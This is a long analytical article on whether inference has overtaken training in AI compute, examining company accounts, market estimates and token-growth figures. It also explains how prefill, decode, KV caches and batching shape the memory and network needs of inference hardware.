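Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used these accounts to separate spending on research compute from spending on inference. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. These are the clearest company figures available because they come from listing documents, but both companies are tiny compared with OpenAI.

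| Source | Period | Inference as a share of | Method | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2026 | All compute, worldwide | Forecast, citing an article from January 2025 | 67% |
| AMD, in Morgan | 2026 | AI accelerator market | Company estimate, no method given | 60% |
| Deloitte | 2025 | All compute, worldwide | Same forecast | 50% |
| AMD, in Morgan | 2025 | AI accelerator market | Company estimate, no method given | 50% |
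| Epoch AI on OpenAI | 2025 | OpenAI's compute | Reported figures | About 50% |
| Epoch AI on Anthropic | 2025 | Anthropic's compute spending | Press reports of year-end projections | 40% |
| Zitron on OpenAI | 2025 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for research and for cost of revenue | Audited accounts | 36% |
| Epoch AI on MiniMax | January–September 2025 | MiniMax's compute spending | Listing documents | 21% |
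| Epoch AI on Z.ai | January–June 2025 | Z.ai's compute spending | Listing documents | 5% |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI | 2024 | OpenAI's compute spending | Press reports of investor documents | 26% |
| Nvidia | About 2023 | Nvidia's data centre revenue | Company estimate | 40% |

The company rows are mostly in dollars, while the whole-market estimates are in compute or chip sales. This difference in units probably explains little of the gap between them, and the choice of whose compute to count matters far more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their accelerators, and a renter normally pays for a chip by the hour, whether it is used for training or inference and however busy it is. A developer's spending should therefore split between training and inference in roughly the same way as its capacity, unless it pays very different prices for the two.

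### Why research takes most of a developer's compute

A developer that charges customers more than its inference costs can't spend more on inference than it earns, but it can spend more than it earns on research if investors will fund it. Z.ai is the extreme case. In the first half of 2025, it had $27 million in revenue and spent $183 million on research compute. Even if it had spent all its revenue on inference, that would have been only 13% of its compute spending.

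Frontier developers, those with the most advanced models, also have to find out what works before they train a model to sell. Epoch AI estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Inference was 26% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 if all research counts as training, but 78% if only final training runs count and other research is excluded from the total. Much of the disagreement over whether inference "has overtaken training" could come from some people counting only the final run as training.

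Other companies do not have to repeat most of this work. A bank can rent access to a model to read loan applications and pay only for inference. A company can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and run it on its own accelerators. The inference compute then appears in the accounts of the company using the model or its cloud provider, while the training cost stays with the developer. MiniMax and Z.ai publish open-weight models, so their accounts understate how much inference their models do worldwide.

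Inference should take a larger share of a developer's compute as the developer earns more revenue per dollar of compute. Sacra's figures put Anthropic's revenue at 0.58 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2025 and 1.77 times in the same months of 2026. A 40% margin in 2025 would mean that inference was 35% of that expense. If the margin had not changed, the share would have tripled to more than 100%, which is impossible, so the margin must have risen. If it rose to 80%, inference's share would still be 35%. Anthropic's 2026 accounts are therefore consistent with a large shift to inference or with no shift.

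### How much of the market these developers make up

If OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals used most of the world's accelerators, their research-heavy accounts would be strong evidence against Su's 60%. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used GPU. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, for a total of about 6.1 million. The Google DeepMind figure is very uncertain, ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

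Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, according to Epoch AI, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them, compared with 51% of about 12 million if it is six months. Epoch AI thinks the five probably had less than half.

These developers use accelerators more than they buy them. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon buy the chips and rent them out, so a chipmaker's sales records would list the cloud company as the customer, not OpenAI. A developer's share of new capacity also matters more to a chipmaker than its share of all installed capacity. The two shares are close for OpenAI. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 13% of the increase and 11% of the year-end stock.

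It is possible to work out how much inference everyone else would have to do for the market-wide estimates to be right. If the five developers use 38% of all compute and devote a share s of it to inference, then

world share = 0.38 × s + 0.62 × share for everyone else

| Inference share at the five developers | Everyone else, if the world is at 50% (AMD and Deloitte, 2025) | Everyone else, if the world is at 60% (AMD, 2026) | Everyone else, if the world is at 67% (Deloitte, 2026) |
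|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 78% | 89% |
| 40% | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 77% |
| 60% | 44% | 60% | 71% |

The explanation works easily for 2025, because with the five at 40% inference, everyone else needs to be at only 56%. AMD's figure for 2026 requires everyone else to be at 72%, which is plausible for a group made up largely of companies that use AI without developing frontier models. Deloitte's two-thirds would mean the others do very little training, unless the five have shifted heavily towards inference. On this test, AMD's estimate is more believable than Deloitte's.

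The weak point is "everyone else", a mixed group whose split is uncertain. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but says the group likely includes smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and users of AI for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. It also estimates that cloud companies' own serving of OpenAI and Anthropic models, all of which is inference, could be up to about 5% of world compute. Smaller developers may lower the group's inference share, if MiniMax and Z.ai are typical.

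Google and Meta belong partly to each group, and the available figures show who uses their chips rather than how much of their work is inference. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so that is roughly an eighth of the total. The cloud share includes serving Gemini models to businesses, which is inference, and capacity that outside customers rent and can use for either training or inference. Meta owned about 10% of the world total, and third-party estimates from mid-2025 attributed around half of this to recommendation systems. Those systems run every time someone opens a feed, so they must do a lot of inference, but they also need training.

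The calculation also treats OpenAI and Anthropic as typical of the five, which they may not be. Google can offer Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine, and may devote a much larger share of its compute to inference than OpenAI does. SpaceXAI has far fewer customers for its models and may devote a smaller share.

These developers' share of the world's computing power is also growing. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world's total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled theirs in 2026 and the other three grew only as fast as the world's total, the five would have about 44% of it by the end of the year. If the five used 40% of their compute for inference, everyone else would need to use 76% of theirs for AMD's figure to be right, and 88% for Deloitte's.

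Epoch AI calculates that at those growth rates OpenAI and Anthropic would go from using 20% of the world's compute to 40% in two and a half years. The five together would then use about 60% of it. If the five still put only 40% of their compute into inference, everyone else would have to put 90% of theirs into inference to keep the worldwide inference share at 60%. Further growth in that share will therefore have to come increasingly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

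## Why is the demand for inference growing, and could it slow?

Inference has grown mainly because each task now uses far more tokens, though more people also use AI than two years ago. A coding agent can use over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code. Demand for chips has grown much more slowly than the number of tokens, because each token now takes roughly a ninth of the compute it did two years ago. If compute per token keeps falling at that rate, and training grows as AMD's figures imply, token use must rise about eightfold a year to keep inference's share of compute steady.

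### Where Su's token count comes from

In July, Su said that the world was consuming more than 35 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a million billion), nearly 160 times as many as two years earlier (158 times, according to AMD's slide), Futurum reports. Morgan traces the curve she showed to *State of the AI Economy*, a 2026 report from Exponential View, a technology newsletter founded by Azeem Azhar. The curve runs from January 2024 to February 2026 and includes both the tokens that models take in and those they generate. A 158-fold rise is equivalent to growing 12.6-fold a year if it took exactly two years, or 11.4-fold a year if it took the 25 months on the chart.

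In an Excess Returns interview, *Full Transcript*, Azhar explained how his team estimated revenue for the report, but not how it counted tokens. For the revenue estimate, the team went through about a thousand companies, removed payments that one AI company passes on to another, and checked the result against known numbers of chips and gigawatts. The estimate leaves out China, and it is unclear whether the token count does too.

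Published versions of the token count also differ. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes the report, gives more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Exponential View for 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI may have used an older estimate, since at 12.6-fold growth a year, monthly usage would have passed 13 quadrillion around October 2025.

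Revenue offers a rough check on the token estimates. Customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, or $10 billion a month, according to Exponential View figures that the economist Brad DeLong discusses in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. At 35 quadrillion tokens a month, that is 29 cents per million tokens. US businesses were paying $1.15 per million in March, according to data from the spending platform Ramp that Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Average revenue per token would then be a quarter of the business price, which is believable because free chatbot answers and search summaries bring in little or nothing. At 13 quadrillion tokens a month, the average would be 75 cents per million, which is more consistent with what businesses pay.

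Few providers publish how many tokens they process. Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 9% of Su's figure. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has collected Google's earlier counts. I/O Fund, an investment research site, gives figures for OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and for Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies.

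| Count | Start | End | Growth at a yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 220 trillion a month, January 2024 | 35 quadrillion a month, February 2026 | 11-fold | Morgan, AMD |
| Google, all products | 480 trillion a month, May 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | 7-fold | Tunguz, PC Gamer |
| Google, direct use by customers' software | 8.3 trillion a month, December 2024 | 430 trillion a month, end of 2025 | 52-fold | Tunguz |
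| OpenRouter | 5 trillion a week, late 2025 | 25 trillion a week, May 2026 | 25-fold | I/O Fund |
| Fireworks AI | 10 trillion a day, October 2025 | 40 trillion a day, July 2026 | 6-fold | I/O Fund |

In October 2025, Tunguz asked whether Google's growth was slowing, because its monthly token total had risen by about 107 trillion a month since July, down from 250 trillion a month between May and July. The pace then recovered to about 270 trillion a month up to May 2026. Percentage growth has still slowed sharply, from a 50-fold rise in the year to May 2025 to a sevenfold rise in the year after.

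The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such token totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real use or practical value. A summary Google places above its search results adds to the count whether or not anyone reads it.

### More users, longer requests and agents

New users can explain only a small part of the 158-fold increase. ChatGPT alone had more than 53 million users in early 2024, and 158 times that number would exceed the world's population of about 8.3 billion. AI could still be used more widely. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 47% of developers used AI daily. According to Azhar, the median company on Ramp spends $11 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend about $7,200.

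A second cause is that reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, which can lengthen a response from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects (2025). The best data on how quickly these models spread come from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, and reasoning models passed half of all tokens within a year, according to Exponential View's (2025) summary. That share includes the text users send to these models, so the reasoning itself makes up a smaller share.

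Inputs have also become longer. Average prompts on OpenRouter quadrupled to more than 6,000 tokens, as users attached more documents, code and earlier conversation. Epoch AI puts the average output there at about 800 tokens, so nearly nine in ten tokens are input. Inputs to coding agents average about 25,000 tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and people who use a chatbot for everyday questions probably send much less.

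Agents increase token use per task the most. According to Exponential View figures cited by The Business Engineer, a single coding question to a reasoning model uses about 1,190 tokens, and a coding chat of several turns uses about 3,390. A coding task done by OpenHands, an open-source agent, uses about 4.17 million tokens, roughly 1,200 times as many as the chat.

Agents can account for most of the tokens used even if only a few users switch to them. Suppose 100 programmers each have one coding chat, using 339,000 tokens between them. If one of them gives the task to an agent instead, the total rises 13-fold to 4.5 million, with no new users. If 13 switch, it rises about 160-fold, as much as Su's count did in two years. Coding agents are among the agents that use the most tokens, so a shift to agents that book travel or sort email would add less.

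The shift is visible in OpenRouter's data, where the share of prompts that lead to a tool call has risen from about 5% to 15% since January 2026. It is also visible at Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, and nearly 2% of what Google processes for all its users.

### Why tokens are a poor guide to chips

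*The State of the AI Economy*, Kostov's short summary of the same report, states that agents use 1,200 times more compute than chat, but that ratio is for tokens. The difference in compute is much smaller because serving systems store and reuse the results for text the model has already processed. In the earlier example of twenty model calls, this cut the input tokens the model had to process from 580,000 to 48,000. If it saved the same proportion of the agent's 4.17 million tokens, the agent would process about 345,000, or roughly 100 times as many as the chat.

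Chip time also depends on the size of the model and the mix of input and output. The table compares three hypothetical workloads of a million tokens each. It again assumes 2N operations per token for a model with N active parameters, with utilisation of 40% for input and 10% for output. A new input token therefore takes as much chip time as 5N operations would at full utilisation, and an output token as much as 20N. The table assigns no chip time to stored input, although in practice it takes up memory.

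| Workload | Active parameters | New input | Stored input | Output | Relative chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | 4 billion | 900,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 32 billion | 80,000 | 880,000 | 40,000 | 1.5 |
| Long reasoning | 32 billion | 100,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 23 |

A provider that replaced its search summaries with long reasoning would need 23 times as many chips for the same number of tokens.

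Epoch AI's estimates show that the same computing power can produce very different numbers of tokens. Epoch calculated how many output tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. This is an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000, and 500 million a second with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

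Su's figure of 35 quadrillion tokens a month is about 13.5 billion a second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, about 1.5 billion of those are output tokens, and these Nvidia chips could handle the whole world's traffic with 8% of their capacity. If the ratio is 128 to one, they would need 21%. These chips make up 40% of the world's computing power, so the traffic would take 3–8% of the total, far below the 60% that AMD gives for inference.

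Several things could explain this gap. Epoch AI's guesses about prices and margins imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6. Operators also need spare chips for busy hours, and many run older, less efficient chips. A count of language model tokens may also leave out inference by recommendation systems and image generators. Still, the token count alone does not support the 60% figure, although Su presented the two together.

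### How compute per token has fallen

AMD's figures make it possible to estimate the fall in compute per token. Epoch AI finds that the world's computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which is 11.6-fold over two years. AMD puts inference's share at 40% in 2024 and 60% in 2026, a further 1.5-fold increase. Therefore

growth in inference compute = 3.4² × 1.5 ≈ 17-fold

fall in compute per token = 158 / 17 ≈ 9-fold

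This is about threefold a year. The result depends on how capacity is measured. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, grows 4.1-fold a year and often limits how fast chips generate tokens. Measuring capacity by bandwidth instead gives a sixfold fall over two years. An error in the token count would change the result proportionally, so if the true rise was 80-fold, compute per token fell by a little under fivefold.

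Stored input accounts for part of the fall. As agents spread, more of the counted tokens are stored text that the model doesn't process again, so average compute per token drops even if the model and chip stay the same.

Smaller models are another reason. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 81.7 in March 2026, according to AMD. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion parameters, scored 80.1 in August 2025. The difference in size overstates the saving in computation, because GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. If the Qwen model uses all 9 billion, it needs less memory but more operations per token.

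Companies can also send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. AMD tried this on 1,488 queries about security threats, with small models on its own hardware and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the large one. The mixture cost $8.23 per user, 43% less than the $14.39 for using the large model throughout. But AMD assumed the software always picked the best model for each query, which real software could not do, so 43% is closer to an upper limit.

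Better software gets more tokens from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one run, which replaces several runs when the draft is right. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. AMD says new versions of its software made three models run 3.3 times faster on average on the same GPU. If the whole industry had gained that much over the two years, stored input and smaller models would have to supply only the remaining 2.8-fold increase.

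### Do cheaper tokens raise use?

Falling costs reduce demand for chips unless people respond by using more tokens. Exponential View estimates, according to The Business Engineer, that a 10% price cut leads people to use 12–18% more tokens, which raises total spending by 1–6%. Google's growth loosely fits this pattern. Its token count rose 50-fold while prices fell 97%, so tokens multiplied by price rose by half.

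However, this estimate probably exaggerates the effect of price, because models improved greatly over the same period. Much of the extra use may have come from people who found that AI could now do a job it had previously failed at. Google itself decided to put summaries into search results, and its users pay nothing for them.

Ramp's data from September 2026 are less encouraging for AMD. The average price US businesses paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents. The top 1% of spenders, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. They may still have used more tokens, since a company that spends 10% less at a price 20% lower buys 12.5% more. But businesses also moved to smaller models, which could reduce the number of chips needed even if token use grew. The share of use going to frontier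 models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. It concluded that tokens from large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to cheaper models. The prediction about users has held up better than the one about prices. Roytburg reports that prices rose when Anthropic and OpenAI released new top models, then declined, and that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%.

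The price of renting chips has gone up, though. A one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 cost $1.70 an hour in mid-2025 and about $2.40 a year later, according to The Business Engineer. Tokens became cheaper over the same period, so demand was growing fast enough to absorb the gains in efficiency, at least until the summer of 2026.

### Token budgets and Su's reply

In the spring of 2026, some companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. Amazon and Meta ran leaderboards of the heaviest users but shut them down in May. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other companies now steer employees to mid-priced models by default. Budgets can still be generous. Uber allows each engineer up to $1,500 a month, which is higher than the spending per employee at nine in ten companies on Ramp.

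A journalist asked Su about budgets at a press session in July. Wallstreetcn's *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* (2026) reports, in Chinese, that she conceded market forecasts are unlikely to be exactly right and customers will keep optimising, but was very confident about demand because with AI, "the more useful it is, the more people want to use it". She added that companies had moved beyond using AI to cut costs and now used it to develop products and create value.

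Su's main evidence was what large customers such as OpenAI and Meta had told AMD. These companies have to plan chips, power and data centres years ahead, so their orders reflect what they expect businesses to spend later. If businesses cut back, their orders would take time to fall. Her point about value also goes further than what most companies report. Exponential View classified the claims about AI that S&P 500 companies made on earnings calls up to early 2026. About 70% were about lower costs, saved time or higher throughput, and only 6% were about higher revenue.

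The research firm SemiAnalysis agreed with Su after talking to large companies about their budgets. It estimates that the heaviest tenth of customers provide most of the revenue from selling model access, and it saw very little risk that they would cut back in 2026. Ramp's August figure, which shows a fall in spending among the heaviest users, is evidence against that view. It covers only one month, and part of the fall reflects lower prices, but it is the first sign of restraint among these customers.

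### Could training catch up?

AMD's figures imply that total training compute grew 2.7-fold from 2025 to 2026, more slowly than the fivefold a year it reports for the leading runs. Suppose total compute was 100 in 2025, with 50 for training. Growth of 3.4-fold brings the total to 340 in 2026, and AMD puts training at 40% of that, or 136. Fivefold growth would have brought training to 250, or 74% of the total.

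AMD's chart of the fivefold growth plots only individual frontier models such as GPT-4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the newest it names is GPT-5, from August 2025. These runs can grow faster than training as a whole because they are a small part of it. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the largest runs started at a tenth of all training worldwide and grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.7-fold, they would make up 18% of it after one year and 34% after two, and would exceed it before the end of the fourth. Long before then, either the largest runs must grow more slowly or training as a whole must grow faster, which would hold back inference's share.

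Reinforcement learning could speed up training in this way, particularly for agents. A coding agent in training attempts many tasks, and each attempt may use millions of tokens. At 4.17 million tokens each, 3.6 million attempts would use 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Reusing stored input would cut the processing considerably, but the model would still have to generate part of that text one token at a time. If AMD counts these attempts, called rollouts, as training, the spread of agents increases demand for both training and inference.

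Whether inference's share rises therefore depends on how fast the number of tokens grows, how fast compute per token falls and how fast training grows. The table starts from a 60% share and assumes training grows 2.7-fold over the next year.

| Growth in tokens | Fall in compute per token | Growth in inference compute | Inference share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6-fold (Su's two-year average) | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 70% |
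| 10-fold (Epoch AI's estimate of demand) | 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 65% |
| 6.7-fold (Google, year to May 2026) | 3-fold | 2.2-fold | 55% |
| 12.6-fold | 6-fold | 2.1-fold | 54% |

Inference's share stays at 60% if tokens grow about eightfold (2.7 times 3). Token totals at Google and Fireworks AI are growing a little more slowly than that, and OpenRouter's is growing about three times as fast. Google's count includes many short search summaries, while OpenRouter mainly serves developers, who adopted agents early. If other office workers adopt agents as programmers have, growth could stay above eightfold for several years. If agents remain mostly a programmer's tool, or companies run them on smaller and smaller models, inference's share could stop rising soon after Su's announcement.

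## What does inference need from chips and racks?

Inference needs fast, plentiful memory more than fast arithmetic. An accelerator generating text for a single user spends less than 1% of its time on arithmetic and the rest waiting for data. Agents need even more memory to hold their long histories. Several companies have designed chips for inference, but most of these either work alongside general-purpose accelerators or can also help train models.

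### Prefill and decode

An accelerator answers a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, and decode then produces the answer one token at a time. Suppose a programmer sends 10,000 tokens of code to a dense model with 70 billion parameters:

1. In prefill, the accelerator passes all 10,000 tokens through the model's layers together. In each layer it calculates a "key" and a "value" for every token, both short lists of numbers, and stores them in the KV cache.
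2. After the last layer, the model outputs the first token of the answer.
3. In decode, the accelerator passes that one token through all the layers. Each layer compares it with the stored keys to calculate how much weight each earlier token should have, then combines the stored values using those weights. It also adds the new token's key and value to the cache.
4. The accelerator repeats step 3 for each further token until the answer is complete.

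Prefill and decode both take about 2 operations per parameter for each token, but they differ in how often the accelerator fetches the parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. In prefill, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for all 10,000 tokens, while in decode it fetches every parameter again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) therefore calls prefill compute-bound, meaning arithmetic limits its speed, and decode memory-bound.

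### Where the limit changes

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Each chip has a crossover point:

crossover = peak operations per second / bytes read per second

Memory bandwidth limits work with an intensity below the crossover, and arithmetic limits work above it. AMD rates its MI455X, the GPU in Helios, at 20 petaflops (20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) with 8-bit numbers and at 23.3 terabytes a second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth. Therefore

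crossover = (20 × 10¹⁵) / (23.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 860 operations per byte

With 8-bit numbers, each parameter takes up one byte, so the model takes up 70 GB. Decode for one user performs only 2 operations per byte. The MI455X needs 3 milliseconds to read the parameters and 7 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so it can run the model at most about 330 times a second. At one token per run, a single user gets at most about 330 tokens a second. Speculative decoding can exceed this limit because one run can confirm several drafted tokens, but a processor with faster arithmetic and the same memory would make almost no difference.

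Prefill for the 10,000-token prompt performs 20,000 operations per byte, 23 times the crossover. The arithmetic takes 70 milliseconds, while reading the parameters still takes 3 milliseconds. The gap between prefill and decode varies with the model and prompt length. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, found that decode needed roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

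Real software falls short of these peak speeds. AMD measured 20 TB/s in a decode test, 86% of the peak, but only 20 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, half of the peak. If the chip also reaches half its peak arithmetic speed at 8 bits, the practical crossover is about 500 operations per byte.

The crossover has been rising because arithmetic speed has improved faster than memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. According to AMD, its MI455X has four times the 8-bit speed of its predecessor, the MI355X, but only 2.9 times the bandwidth. That raised the crossover from about 630 to 860. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, also found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35%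 from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory became much cheaper until a shortage in 2026.

### Batching and its limits

Operators can raise arithmetic intensity by batching, or running many requests through the model together. The accelerator then reads each parameter once per step and uses it for every request in the batch. With B requests, an 8-bit dense model performs 2B operations per byte, so the MI455X reaches its crossover at about 430 requests. If we ignore the KV cache, those 430 users could each get 330 tokens a second, about 140,000 in total, with the same memory traffic as serving one user.

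The KV cache makes this impossible for all but very short texts, because each request has its own cache and the accelerator must read all of it at every step. The size of one request's cache is

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A KV head is one set of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads per layer with a head size of 128, so it stores 163,840 numbers per token. Patel and Singh calculate that a cache of 16-bit numbers takes up 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. Using 8-bit numbers halves these sizes.

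The next table uses an 8-bit cache and a context (the prompt plus the output so far) of 10,000 tokens per request. Each request then adds 1.6 GB to the 70 GB that the MI455X reads at every step.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 ms | 325 | 325 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 4.4 ms | 227 | 4,500 | 4% |
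| 100 | 10.0 ms | 100 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 220 | 18.5 ms | 54 | 11,900 | 10% |

The chip's 432 GB of memory is full at 220 simultaneous requests. Generating a token takes 37 times as much chip time when the chip serves one user as when it serves 220. Most of that saving is reached by 100 requests, and going from 100 to 220 raises total output by only 19% while almost halving the speed for each user.

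The right balance between speed and efficiency depends on the use. People read more slowly than 54 tokens a second, so a chatbot can use large batches. An agent that makes twenty model calls and generates 500 tokens in each would spend about three minutes on decode at 54 tokens a second and half a minute at 325. Programmers may pay extra for the faster speed, which gives providers a reason to run part of their hardware at low efficiency.

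More memory would let the operator serve more requests at once, but it would not bring the MI455X to its crossover of 860 operations per byte. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads share each KV head, so the chip performs 16 operations for each byte of cache it reads, however many requests it serves. With this model, it can reach the crossover only if contexts average less than about 1,000 tokens. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialised prefill and decode chips, found that decode becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed in large batches, but memory remains the limit for agents with long contexts.

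### How agents fill the memory

Once the parameters are loaded, an MI455X has 362 GB left for caches. The table shows how many requests fit in that memory as contexts get longer. The figures are for a model built like Llama 3 70B with an 8-bit cache, and the last row uses a longer context than Llama 3 itself supports.

| Context per request | KV cache per request | Requests that fit | Tokens a second in total |
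|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.7 GB | 552 | 29,800 |
| 48,000 tokens | 7.9 GB | 46 | 2,500 |
| 128,000 tokens | 21 GB | 17 | 930 |
| 300,000 tokens | 49 GB | 7 | 390 |

The agent fixing a payment fault reached 48,000 tokens after twenty model calls. Nvidia expects much longer tasks, with hundreds or thousands of steps and contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026). With a context of 300,000 tokens, the chip produces about one seventy-sixth as many tokens as it does with a context of 4,000.

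Waiting for tools wastes memory too. While an agent's test suite runs for 30 seconds, the operator can keep the agent's 7.9 GB cache in the GPU's memory, where it takes up space another request could use, or move it to cheaper memory elsewhere. The operator can also delete the cache and repeat the prefill, which for 48,000 tokens takes at least a third of a second with the GPU running at its full arithmetic speed.

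Model designers have shrunk the key-value cache by changing how attention works. If each of Llama 3 70B's 64 attention heads had its own keys and values, as in older designs, the cache would be eight times as large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses keys and values before storing them, which shrinks the cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the older design, according to Patel and Singh. Changes like these can reduce demand for memory faster than chipmakers can add memory, so a forecast of memory needs based on today's models could be much too high.

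### Why one chip is not enough

Mixture-of-experts models, the most common kind of sparse model, need less computation but no less memory. They replace the largest part of each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a routing calculation selects a few for each token. With 8-bit parameters, an MI455X could read the 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2.6 uses per token in 1.4 milliseconds, less than half the time it needs for the dense 70-billion model. But all of Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters must stay in memory because any of them could be used for the next token. Storing them takes at least three MI455Xs, not counting the memory needed for caches.

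Batching also works less well, because different tokens use different experts. If tokens spread evenly, each expert processes about 3% of them, so the batch must be about 31 times as large to keep the arithmetic units equally busy. This raises the crossover from 430 requests to about 13,000. Even prefill can become memory-bound. With a 10,000-token prompt, each expert processes about 320 tokens, or 640 operations per byte, which is below the MI455X's crossover of 860. *FengHuang* reports the same tendency in sparse models.

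A rack of linked accelerators makes such models practical by pooling memory and requests. Spread over 72 GPUs, 13,000 requests come to about 190 per GPU. Linking chips can also speed up a single answer. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the parameters can read them all in an eighth of the time, which for the dense 70-billion-parameter model would be 0.4 milliseconds instead of 3.

However, the chips must exchange partial results before they can move on. They usually do this twice per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges for every token. If each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token, and the user gets about 850 tokens a second instead of 2,700. More network bandwidth would hardly help, because each message for one user is only about 16 kilobytes, and an MI455X's links could carry it in about 0.01 microseconds. Nearly all of the 5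 microseconds is spent starting, routing and coordinating the messages. Ma and Patterson therefore argue that designers of inference networks should prioritize low delay over high bandwidth.

One way to reduce delay is to shorten the route between chips, as Google has done for inference. Its earlier networks arrange chips in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect, which suits training because most traffic goes between neighbours. In an 8 × 8 × 16 grid of 1,024 chips, a message may need up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that a new layout called Boardfly cuts this maximum to seven. The reduction matters most for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send a token to any other.

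### How training differs

Training resembles prefill, because the accelerator processes many known tokens at once and reuses each parameter many times. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of each chip. Developers typically give each group of chips different text, and each group calculates its own corrections to the parameters. The groups must combine these corrections before they start the next step. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, each group has 140 GB of corrections to combine. Training therefore needs very high bandwidth between groups, but a few extra microseconds of delay make little difference.

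Training clusters are also much larger than the groups of chips that serve a model. Google's network can link over 134,000 of its TPU 8t training chips, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. If one chip fails during training, the others may have to wait or go back to a saved copy. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, gives a target of over 97% productive time. At 97%, a cluster of 134,000 chips would lose the equivalent of about 4,000 chips' work. A failure during inference normally interrupts only the requests on the affected machines.

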